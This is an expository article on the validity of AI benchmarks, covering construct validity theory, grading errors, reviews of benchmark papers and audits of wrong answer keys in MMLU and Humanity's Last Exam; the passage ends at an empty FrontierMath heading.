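# Benchmark validity: how AI benchmarks come to measure the wrong thing, and why this is found out late

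## What a benchmark score claims, and what makes the claim valid

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. A developer runs a system on every item and publishes the percentage it passes. People mostly care about this percentage as evidence of something broader, such as programming ability, medical knowledge or safety, and they rely on it when they buy software, plan research and draft regulation.

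In psychological testing, a construct is an ability or property that a score stands for but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is good evidence about the construct. When construct validity is low, a score can be an accurate count of passes and still mislead people who rely on it.

### From a construct to a number

GSM8K is a convenient example because its items are simple enough to check by hand. OpenAI researchers built it to study a weakness of the language models of the time, which did poorly on problems that needed several steps of reasoning (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Paid writers produced about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells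 clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out how many she sold altogether, which is 72. Every problem takes two to eight steps, and the designers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

A benchmark's grader is whatever determines whether a system passes an item. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a human or another model. GSM8K uses an answer key with one number per problem, and a system passes an item if its final number matches the one in the key. Researchers call this rule exact match.

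*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K to show how the parts of a benchmark relate to each other. The construct, which the paper calls the "phenomenon", is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short grade-school math questions, and the metric is exact match. The claim based on these is that a model with a high score is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning.

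Each link of that chain involved a choice, and other choices would have given other numbers. Cobbe and colleagues found that calculation mistakes were a common source of error, so they trained their models to call a calculator. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had models do the arithmetic themselves. Both report accuracy on GSM8K, but the first figure largely excludes skill at arithmetic. The form of the answer also affects the score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a fairly small model to give the final number directly, without writing out the steps, its score on the same problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

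*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: a background concept (the loose idea), a systematized concept (an explicit definition), the measurement instrument, and the individual measurements it produces. The paper argues that AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument without defining the concept. For GSM8K, the definition would state what counts as mathematical reasoning, including whether untangling an awkwardly worded question or making a lucky guess is part of it.

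Grading also introduces errors. The grader checks only the final number, so a solution with flawed reasoning passes if its answer is right, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. The answer key can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues had other workers solve each problem, kept it only if the two answers matched, and estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained breaking errors. Yet one of the three sample problems in the paper has a wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which uses 22 of the 36 sodas and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an unexplained 3 to the number drunk and gets 11 left over.

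The grader rejects the right answer, 14, which is a false fail, and accepts the wrong answer, 11, which is a false pass. The soda problem is a flawed item, meaning one whose key, wording or grader makes its result uninformative or misleading.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists met these difficulties long before AI researchers did. The term construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that set out in the early 1950s to specify which qualities of a test its developers should investigate before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl gave the idea its classic form in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A common way to validate a test had been to correlate its scores with an accepted outside measure, called a criterion. For example, scores on an aptitude test might be compared with later job performance. This works if the criterion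 is what one cares about, but it works badly for anxiety or intelligence, because every available criterion is only a partial sign of them.

Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, there is nothing to report beyond that correlation and the conditions of the experiment. But once a psychologist proposes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over failed exams. In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. This evidence supports the anxiety interpretation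 without any change to the test itself, which is why they write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Failed predictions are harder to interpret than successful ones. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when a result contradicts the proposed reading of a score, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. If a model with a high reasoning score turns out to be a poor tutor, the benchmark may be at fault, but so may the theory that reasoning ability makes a good tutor, or the way tutoring was tested. The criterion used to check a test is also not always the better measure. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but nobody would now correct a thermometer because it disagreed with touch. Cronbach and Meehl still put the burden of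 proof on the test when someone has to act on its score.

Messick combined these strands into one account in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both how people interpret a score and what they do because of it. A score depends on the test items, the respondents and the setting, so an interpretation that is valid for one population may not be valid for another. This matters when AI researchers test models on human exams. Evidence that a licensing exam separates good medical students from weak ones doesn't establish that it does the same for language models, which may reach the same answers by quite different means.

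Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a working procedure from the early 1990s on. Whoever proposes a reading of a score writes it out as an argument, inference by inference, from the answers on the test to the decision at the end, and then looks for evidence on each step. For GSM8K the argument might run like this:

1. The model's final number matches the key, so the model solved the problem.
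2. It solved most of the 1,000 test problems, so it would solve most grade-school word problems of this kind.
3. It solves such problems, so it is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning.
4. It is good at multi-step mathematical reasoning, so a school can use it as a tutor.

Rechecking the answer key helps show that a matching number means the model solved the problem, but not that a model that can reason can also tutor. If any inference fails, the conclusion loses its support, however good the evidence for the others. More ambitious claims also need more evidence, so "This model can reason" is harder to defend than the fairly modest claim "This model solves most grade-school word problems."

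Researchers disagree about whether the definition of validity should cover how a test is used. Messick counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word then covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. A benchmark could be an excellent measure of mathematical reasoning, and a school could still be wrong to buy a tutor because of the tutor's score on it. Some recent work on AI uses the narrower definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example, judges whether safety evaluations support the claims people draw from them and sets aside the consequences of using them. The choice of definition probably makes little practical difference for most benchmarks,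 because buyers and regulators usually justify their use of a score by what they take it to mean.

### Too little of the construct, or too much of something else

Messick named two major threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ between test-takers for reasons unrelated to the construct. Every test suffers from both to some degree.

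Bean and colleagues give an AI example of a test that is too narrow. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on a benchmark that reuses these questions is no evidence of how well a model solves problems with large, awkward numbers.

A benchmark can also score a model too low because it tests something other than the ability it is meant to measure. Some benchmarks accept an answer only in a strict format, such as JSON, a notation for structured data, and producing the format can be hard in itself. A model that knows the answer but misplaces a bracket is marked wrong. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get scores below what they know.

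Irrelevant easiness raises scores instead. It arises when an item's wording or format gives the answer away, or when some test-takers already know the material, like a musician who has already practised the piece set in a sight-reading exam. The close counterparts in AI are shortcuts, which are ways to score well on an item without the ability it is meant to test, and contamination, which is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that answers 11 to the soda problem has quite possibly seen it before, since sound reasoning leads to 14.

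What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called deciding this "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American teachers' standards call mathematical power. GSM8K has the same ambiguity. Its creators say that much of the difficulty lies in interpreting the question correctly. Reading skill distorts the score if the claim is about calculation but belongs in it if the claim is about solving problems that people describe in ordinary language, so the construct has to be defined before anyone can tell which applies.

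### Task validity and outcome validity

Many newer benchmarks test AI agents, systems that carry out a job in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The result may be a repaired program or an altered database, which is harder to grade than a number. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates the validity of the task from the validity of the grading. Task validity means that a system can solve an item if and only if it has the ability the item tests. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the system did the task.

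Each "if and only if" can break in two directions.

| Link | Undeserved pass | Undeserved fail |
|---|---|---|
| From ability to task (task validity) | Shortcut: the system does the task without the ability | Impossible or broken task: the system has the ability and still cannot do it |
| From task to verdict (outcome validity) | False pass: the grader accepts failed work | False fail: the grader rejects good work |

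Suppose an item asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent can open a folder containing the corrected code. If the agent copies that code, the software tests correctly report a pass, but the score is not evidence of programming skill. Outcome validity holds, but task validity fails. Now suppose the folder is removed and the agent writes its own repair, but gets only half of it right. If the tests never run the other half, they wrongly report a pass, so outcome validity fails even though the task is sound. Finding both problems requires examining the setup as well as the tests.

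A benchmark could pass both checks on every item and still underrepresent its construct. For example, even if every AIME question were graded flawlessly, the set would still contain only questions with easy numbers.

### Reliability, and the kinds of evidence for validity

A reliable benchmark gives much the same score when someone repeats the measurement. With 1,000 items and a success rate near 60%, the luck of which items are in the set moves the score by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard error), and adding items reduces that variation. Validity requires reliability, because a score that is mostly noise supports no interpretation. But adding items doesn't correct a systematic fault, and neither does repeating the test with the same items and grader. The key to the soda problem, for example, will reject 14 every time. Agreement between measures that could have gone wrong in different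 ways is much better evidence of validity than agreement between repeated runs.

AI researchers have taken over the testing vocabulary for the places where such evidence can come from. Bean and colleagues use it, as does *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate agents:

- **Content validity:** the items cover all the important parts of the construct, including those that are hard to measure.
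- **Convergent validity:** scores agree with other measures of the same construct.
- **Discriminant validity:** scores do not follow measures of different constructs.
- **Predictive validity:** scores forecast later performance, for example after a company has put the system to work.
- **Ecological validity:** the tasks and conditions resemble those of real use.

Messick treated all these kinds of evidence as contributing to one judgment, and did not require every kind in every case. Sometimes one kind is unavailable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, for example, leaves out comparison with a validated standard because no such standard exists for the constructs it examines.

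Comparisons between systems also become uninformative as a benchmark approaches saturation, the point at which the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate systems. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, add that scores can bunch together below the nominal maximum. This bunching weakens the inference from a small gap in scores to a real gap in ability, though they note that it does not prove a benchmark invalid.

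### How a faulty grader yields a believable total

The effect of grader errors on a score takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of items that the system really solves. Let *b* be the false-fail rate, the share of its right answers that the grader rejects, and *a* the false-pass rate, the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Passes then come from right answers that survive the grader and wrong answers that slip through:

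observed = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If *p* = 0.60, *b* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.20, the system solves 60 out of 100 items, of which the grader passes 54 and rejects 6. The system gets the other 40 wrong, but the grader passes 8 of them. The observed score is therefore 62%, two points above the true 60%. The score is this close only because the 6 false fails and 8 false passes nearly cancel, even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

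A score of 62 out of 100 could come from a system that solves 62 items and a perfect grader. It could also come from a system that solves only 40 and a grader that rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones (38 passes plus 24). A plausible score is therefore no evidence that the grader is sound.

Errors that cancel for one system may also not cancel for another. With the error rates of the first example, the formula reduces to 0.20 + 0.70*p*. A system that can solve 10% of the items scores 27%, nearly three times its true rate. One that solves 95% scores 86.5%, and a flawless one scores 90%. Every true difference between two systems shrinks by 30%. If the grader makes errors at the same rates for both systems, their order is preserved, but the rates may differ. Suppose a rival truly solves 55% of the items, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and its right ones tidier,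 so that *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.05. It then scores 63.5% and overtakes the better system.

Anyone who knew *a* and *b* could calculate the true score as (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60. Estimating them requires an item audit, in which experts, models or both check each item, and a review of the answers that the grader accepted and rejected. It also requires item-level results, which record which system passed which item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that many validity problems are invisible without these records, which every benchmark run produces and evaluators routinely discard once they have the total. To show that keeping them is feasible, the paper compiles 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Even a corrected score needs careful interpretation, because *p* counts every item that the system solved, including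 those it solved by a shortcut or from memory.

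## What reviews of benchmark papers found

To judge whether a benchmark score supports a claim, a reader can start by checking whether the paper that introduced the benchmark defines the construct the benchmark is meant to measure, explains why the tasks represent it and tests whether scores behave as they should. Several research teams have reviewed large numbers of benchmark papers to find out how often authors take these steps.

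### From two case studies to 445 papers

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which strongly influenced the recent debate, examined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these benchmarks as progress towards general visual or linguistic ability. Raji and colleagues objected that nobody had derived the tasks from a theory of those abilities, and that the tasks looked more like samples of whatever the developers could easily get. Shared benchmarks had spread in the 1980s through speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers could check whether a test resembled the practical job it represented. They can't make that check for general language understanding, because it doesn't correspond to any single job.

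Two cases can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers and users. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, scored lowest, with 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. For 17 of the 24, the developers had published no easy-to-run script for reproducing their results. But most of the criteria concern documentation and ease of use, and all carry equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability tested. Reuel and colleagues did not score construct validity itself, because judging it would take detailed analysis by experts in each field.

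Bean and colleagues centred a much larger review on construct validity. They collected papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then narrowed them down in three steps.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers collected | 46,114 |
| Title or abstract contains "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" | 2,189 |
| GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judges that the paper introduces a new text or image benchmark | 522 |
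| Human reviewers confirm that the paper belongs in the study | 445 |

On a sample of 50 papers, the automatic filter kept eight of the nine that a human would have included. The review therefore probably missed some benchmarks, though nine papers are too few to estimate how many. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions, called a codebook, about each paper's phenomenon, task, metric and claims. Each paper had one primary reviewer.

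### What the authors reported

The table gives the main results. Its last column comes from a random subset of 46 papers that two reviewers read independently.

| Question | Answer | Share of papers on which two reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Do the authors define what they measure? | Yes in 78.2% | 54% |
| Is the definition contested? | Yes in 47.8% of papers with a definition | 49% |
| Do they use complete real-world tasks? | Yes in under 10% | 32% |
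| Do they use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results? | Yes in 16.0% | Not reported |
| Do they offer evidence of construct validity? | Yes in 53.4% | 54% |
| Do they compare models with humans? | Yes in 32.4% | 80% |

The first two rows together imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks came with a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). Researchers can reasonably disagree about what "harmlessness" is, so a contested definition doesn't make a benchmark bad. But two harmlessness benchmarks may measure different things, and a reader has to check which definition a score is based on.

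Few benchmarks used realistic tasks. One that did has models turn a plain-language request into a working database query. About 41% of the papers used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the participants in a fictional conversation believe. Evidence about performance outside the benchmark was even rarer than realistic tasks, though it is probably the most useful kind for a buyer. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the counts in their codebook show that most of that figure comes from 119 benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23, or about 5%, made an actual comparison. The codebook's example is comparing scores on a medical exam with results from supporting doctors in practice.

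The 53.4% figure is also generous, because it counts papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. It doesn't mean that half of the benchmarks passed a test of validity.

Reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Two reviewers agreed on this question 93% of the time. Benchmark authors seem to overstate their own results fairly rarely. Much of the overstatement may come later, when other people cite the scores.

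### How far to trust the percentages

Raw agreement is hard to compare across questions, because guessing produces more agreement on a question with two possible answers than on one with five. Bean and colleagues therefore also calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

kappa = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the share of papers on which two reviewers agreed and *k* is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected if reviewers picked answers at random. The mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers.

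Kappa varied widely around the mean. For whether a paper defines its phenomenon at all, it was 0.073. The reviewers agreed on 54% of papers, less than the 66% or so expected if two reviewers had ignored the papers and each answered "yes" at random 78.2% of the time (0.782² + 0.218²). They evidently had different ideas of what counts as a definition. The 78.2% figure may still be a fair average of their opinions if strict and lenient reviewers balanced out, but a stricter panel could have produced a much lower number. The figures for real-world tasks (kappa 0.146) and evidence of validity (0.305) need similar caution, while the one for human comparisons (0.610) is more reliable.

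Tighter instructions can help coders agree. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), a much smaller audit, two trained coders applied a fixed rubric and had to support every non-zero score with a quotation. They agreed on 92% of 88 judgments, with a kappa of 0.85 (a different version of the statistic, so the comparison is rough). The scores lost some nuance, because a benchmark that partly addressed a quality could still get a zero for it.

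The 16.0% figure for statistics has no published agreement rate, although the question sounds more factual than most. Other reviews have produced very different numbers:

- In the *BetterBench* sample, 10 of 24 benchmarks had repeated runs or some report of significance or uncertainty.
- *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a language model as the grader when comparing systems. About 46% reported uncertainty, according to a model that coded the papers.
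- Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 94% of 210 safety benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

These results are compatible because a disclaimer is much easier to write than a significance test and because the samples differ. The 16.0% applies to benchmark papers at academic conferences, and only to those whose authors used statistics to compare results.

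As Ulurmak and Kurban point out, the differences that the other 84% reported may still be meaningful. On a benchmark with 1,000 items, a gap of 20 percentage points between two models is far too large to be luck, even if no error bar is reported, but a gap of two points could easily be luck. Readers who have the item-level results can calculate the error bars themselves, so this omission is easier to fix than a missing definition.

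### Company announcements and safety tests

Bean and colleagues covered papers only up to 2024 and excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Two reviews from 2026 cover some of what that review left out. Neither uses the same codebook, so they add to the earlier findings but don't update the percentages.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

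Baack and colleagues also found that model developers often relabel what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements examined presented it that way. Some developers listed it under reasoning, and xAI switched from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA's creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they struggle to check, but developers use its Diamond version as a general measure of knowledge and reasoning. Any evidence of validity in the original papers doesn't carry over to these new interpretations. The exact shares are open to some doubt because one author assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the co-authors discussed the assignments.

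Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only for known kinds of harm with prompts fixed in advance, and that 68% test an isolated model in single exchanges. Only 38% tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard. Without such a link, a model with half the toxicity score of another doesn't necessarily expose users to half as much harm. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative rather than precise.

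*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 87% of 31 safety-benchmark papers had an accessible code repository, compared with 44% of similar papers that did not introduce a benchmark. Access to the code lets outsiders look for faults in a benchmark, though it doesn't make the benchmark valid.

### Why the gaps persist

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) gathered explanations for such omissions from about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own name. They began with well-cited critiques and followed citations in both directions, then sorted the complaints into nine groups. These include construct validity, poor documentation, commercial pressure, gaming, saturation and risks that nobody has thought to test for.

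Several of the explanations concern rewards. Researchers gain more status from building models than from careful work on datasets, and companies use high scores as marketing. A benchmark can also become a standard by accident, because its creators released it with a model that became popular. Other researchers then cite it because others do. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't treat citation counts as a sign of quality, and that benchmarks cannot be the main evidence that an AI system is safe. The EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing safety, for example in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

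The reviewers also consider whether anyone needs what a benchmark is meant to measure. One study they cite compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted AI to help with, and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks. Because Eriksson and colleagues deliberately selected papers critical of benchmarks, their nine groups show what kinds of problem occur but not how often.

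### What a missing justification means

A lack of validity evidence is a good reason not to rely on a benchmark score for an important decision, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) goes too far when it cites Bean and colleagues' figures on contested definitions and missing validation to infer that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review recorded whether authors gave evidence of validity. A benchmark without that evidence may still work, just as an untested thermometer may be accurate.

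When Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K, they found no error analysis and recommended adding a hidden set of questions to guard against contamination. They still judged the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math, but doubted whether its scores are evidence of logical reasoning.

Conversely, a team can describe its methods fully and get credit from a reviewer for every step, even though the items contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, required each question to be precise, unambiguous and solvable, yet outside reviewers later found published research that contradicted many of its chemistry and biology answers.

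Other methods can test validity more directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares models' scores across 56 benchmarks instead of relying on what the benchmarks' authors wrote. Finding errors in individual items requires still closer reading. In their assessment of GSM8K, Bean and colleagues did not mention that the answer given for the soda problem is wrong, an error a reader can find only by doing the sum.

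## Rechecking questions and answer keys

An item audit is a check of all or part of a benchmark for errors like the one in the soda problem. Auditors have rechecked three of the best-known benchmarks: MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

### How an item audit works

Auditors first choose which items to check. A random sample lets them estimate the share of flawed items in the whole benchmark. If they pick items that models fail or answer differently, they find more errors per hour, but the error rate applies only to items of that kind.

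Reviewers then judge each item. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had their reviewers check, in order, whether the question is clear, whether the answer options are clear, whether exactly one option is correct, and whether the key gives that option. The step at which an item fails determines how its flaw is classified. For example, an item with two synonymous correct options is classified as having more than one correct answer.

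These questions don't cover the grader. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark where the answer key was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". The question and the key were both fine, so an auditor would have to read the models' answers too to find the fault. Reading them adds to an already large job. Stanford AI Lab points out that MMLU alone has over 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and each subject needs its own experts.

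Auditors need a rule for settling disagreements between reviewers, and the choice of rule can greatly change how many items they flag. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound items, independently of the others. Three reviewers who decide by majority will then flag 2.8% of sound items, but they will flag 27% if one objection is enough.

Reviewers also overlook errors, so the share of items they flag doesn't show how many are flawed. A 5% flag rate could mean that 5% of the items are flawed and reviewers caught them all, or that 40% are flawed and they caught one in eight.

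### MMLU

MMLU's creators collected its questions from freely available online sources with the help of students. Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700, tracing them to their original source where they could. Gema and colleagues estimated from the resulting set, MMLU-Redux, that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors.

The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and about a third had a wrong key. Some faults came from careless copying. In College Chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, which shifted the other options down and cut off the real option D. Other faults are harder to explain, such as a Formal Logic key that lists a formula as correct but the same formula without its redundant brackets as wrong.

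To test how consistent the checking was, three annotators judged the same questions in five subjects. Their agreement on whether a question was flawed, measured by a version of kappa, was perfect in Formal Logic (1.0) but only 0.64 in Human Sexuality. The total number of flawed questions therefore depends partly on judgment, especially in subjects where the answers are less clear-cut.

Gema and colleagues also report that model rankings changed when they removed the flawed questions. In Virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. But only 43 questions remained, so its score of 93% is 40 right answers, and the 91% scored by the models in fifth place is 39. Removing flawed questions can't explain another reported change, the fall in GPT-4's Human Sexuality score from 91% to 43%. Even if only 43 questions had remained, as in Virology, GPT-4 would have needed about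 24 wrong answers among them, and it had originally missed only 9% of the questions. The two scores probably come from runs with different settings. The evidence about how MMLU's errors affected the rankings is much weaker than the evidence that the errors exist.

Two years later, models had become good enough to help with the search. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models were right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that neither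 the key nor the models had picked. MMLU-Redux had already accounted for 34 of the wrong keys, and 29 were new.

In one of the disputed questions, an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both US net exports and US gross domestic product (GDP) fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

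A unanimous objection from twelve models was thus a very reliable sign of a wrong key, but most wrong keys didn't get one. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and the models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%. If it misses the same share elsewhere, there are about 160 wrong keys in all, given the 63 it found, or 3% of the questions. This rough estimate is consistent with the 6.49% from MMLU-Redux, which also counts unclear questions.

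Models may agree with some faulty answer keys because they have memorised them. Gema and colleagues found that, in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models scored at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. They saw this as a possible sign of contamination.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that were meant to be at the limit of expert knowledge. FutureHouse noticed errors in the chemistry and biology questions while testing its AI literature-search agents on them. Using AI analysis and human review, it then found that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only questions in those subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* traces the problem to the original review, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not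 have to fully check the answer.

The organisers responded with their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Their experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through the whole set in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately. Several models made eight attempts at each item, and in-house experts then weighed all the evidence. An item passed unchanged only if both its question and its answer looked sound. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs for items that seemed fixable, and in-house experts chose or combined the proposals.

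Of the items, 668 (27%) passed unchanged. Zhai and colleagues revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain, but not all of these were wrong. Many of the revised items had faults only in the worked solution, which graders ignore. Many of the uncertain items came from engineering and the humanities, where the team didn't attempt repairs because it could not settle the answers reliably.

The results suggest that about 26% of the text-only items had faults that could affect a score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the text-only items whose question or answer changed, and 10 points on the full text-only set. If its score on the unchanged items stayed about the same, the changed items make up 10/38 of the set. The same calculation gives a similar figure for nearly all of the other models.

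| Who checked | Items | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| The organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only, all subjects | Question or answer needed revision | About 26% (calculated from the scores) |

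These figures are compatible because they are based on different questions and standards. Most experts may still accept an answer that a published study contradicts. The rules for settling disputes also differed. The organisers pointed out that flagging a question whenever a single reviewer dissents counts more questions as wrong than their own procedure does. In chemistry and biology, between a sixth and a third of the answers seem open to serious challenge.

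One of the corrected items concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second, draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked how often the main model accepts the proposals if the same model plays both roles. In theory it always does, because the chance of acceptance depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which are then identical. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that the hardware introduces tiny rounding differences, so a system that understood the method would have failed the item.

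Every model that Zhai and colleagues report on scored higher after the revision, by about 8 to 11 points. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48% and stayed first. No model overtook another, but Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5 points to less than 2. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals. A greater worry is that models helped check the answers, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

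### Why difficult benchmarks collect wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models failed. This was meant to remove easy questions, but an easy question with a wrong answer key can still get through, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys. Models fail 98% of these, since they only occasionally give the same wrong answer as the key, and they fail 30% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 submissions:

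- 50 have wrong keys, and 49 of them survive the filter.
- 950 are sound, and 285 of them survive.

Of the 334 remaining questions, 49 now have wrong keys, or 15%, three times the original share. If the models are better and fail only 10% of the sound questions, 95 sound questions remain along with the same 49 flawed ones, and the flawed share rises to 34%, even though the submitted questions are no worse. The filter concentrates errors more as models improve, and if models could solve every sound question, only flawed ones would remain.

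Checking after the filter helps a lot. If reviewers catch and remove 80% of the wrong keys in the second example, about 10 remain among 105 questions, or 9%. But reviewers find these questions the hardest to check, so catching 80% would be difficult.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measures this effect in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and an official answer counts as disputed if at most three of them gave it. One example is "photoshop", which only one person gave. Of all questions, 13% have a disputed answer, compared with 53% of the questions that every tested model fails. Disputed questions were therefore about 7.5 times as likely as undisputed ones to be failed by every model. The invented numbers in the two calculations above give ratios of 3.3 and 9.8, so they are not far-fetched.

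The effect doesn't always occur. *Hard or Mislabeled?* also examined AdVQA, whose creators deliberately kept questions that fooled models. AdVQA had a lower share of disputed answers than VQA v2, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Good checking after the filter or more careful question writing could explain this.

The revision of Humanity's Last Exam indirectly supports the filtering explanation. GPT-5.2's score on the revised questions rose from 14% to 52%, well above its 43% on the whole revised benchmark. Many of these questions were apparently not especially hard once they had a correct answer key.

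### FrontierMath

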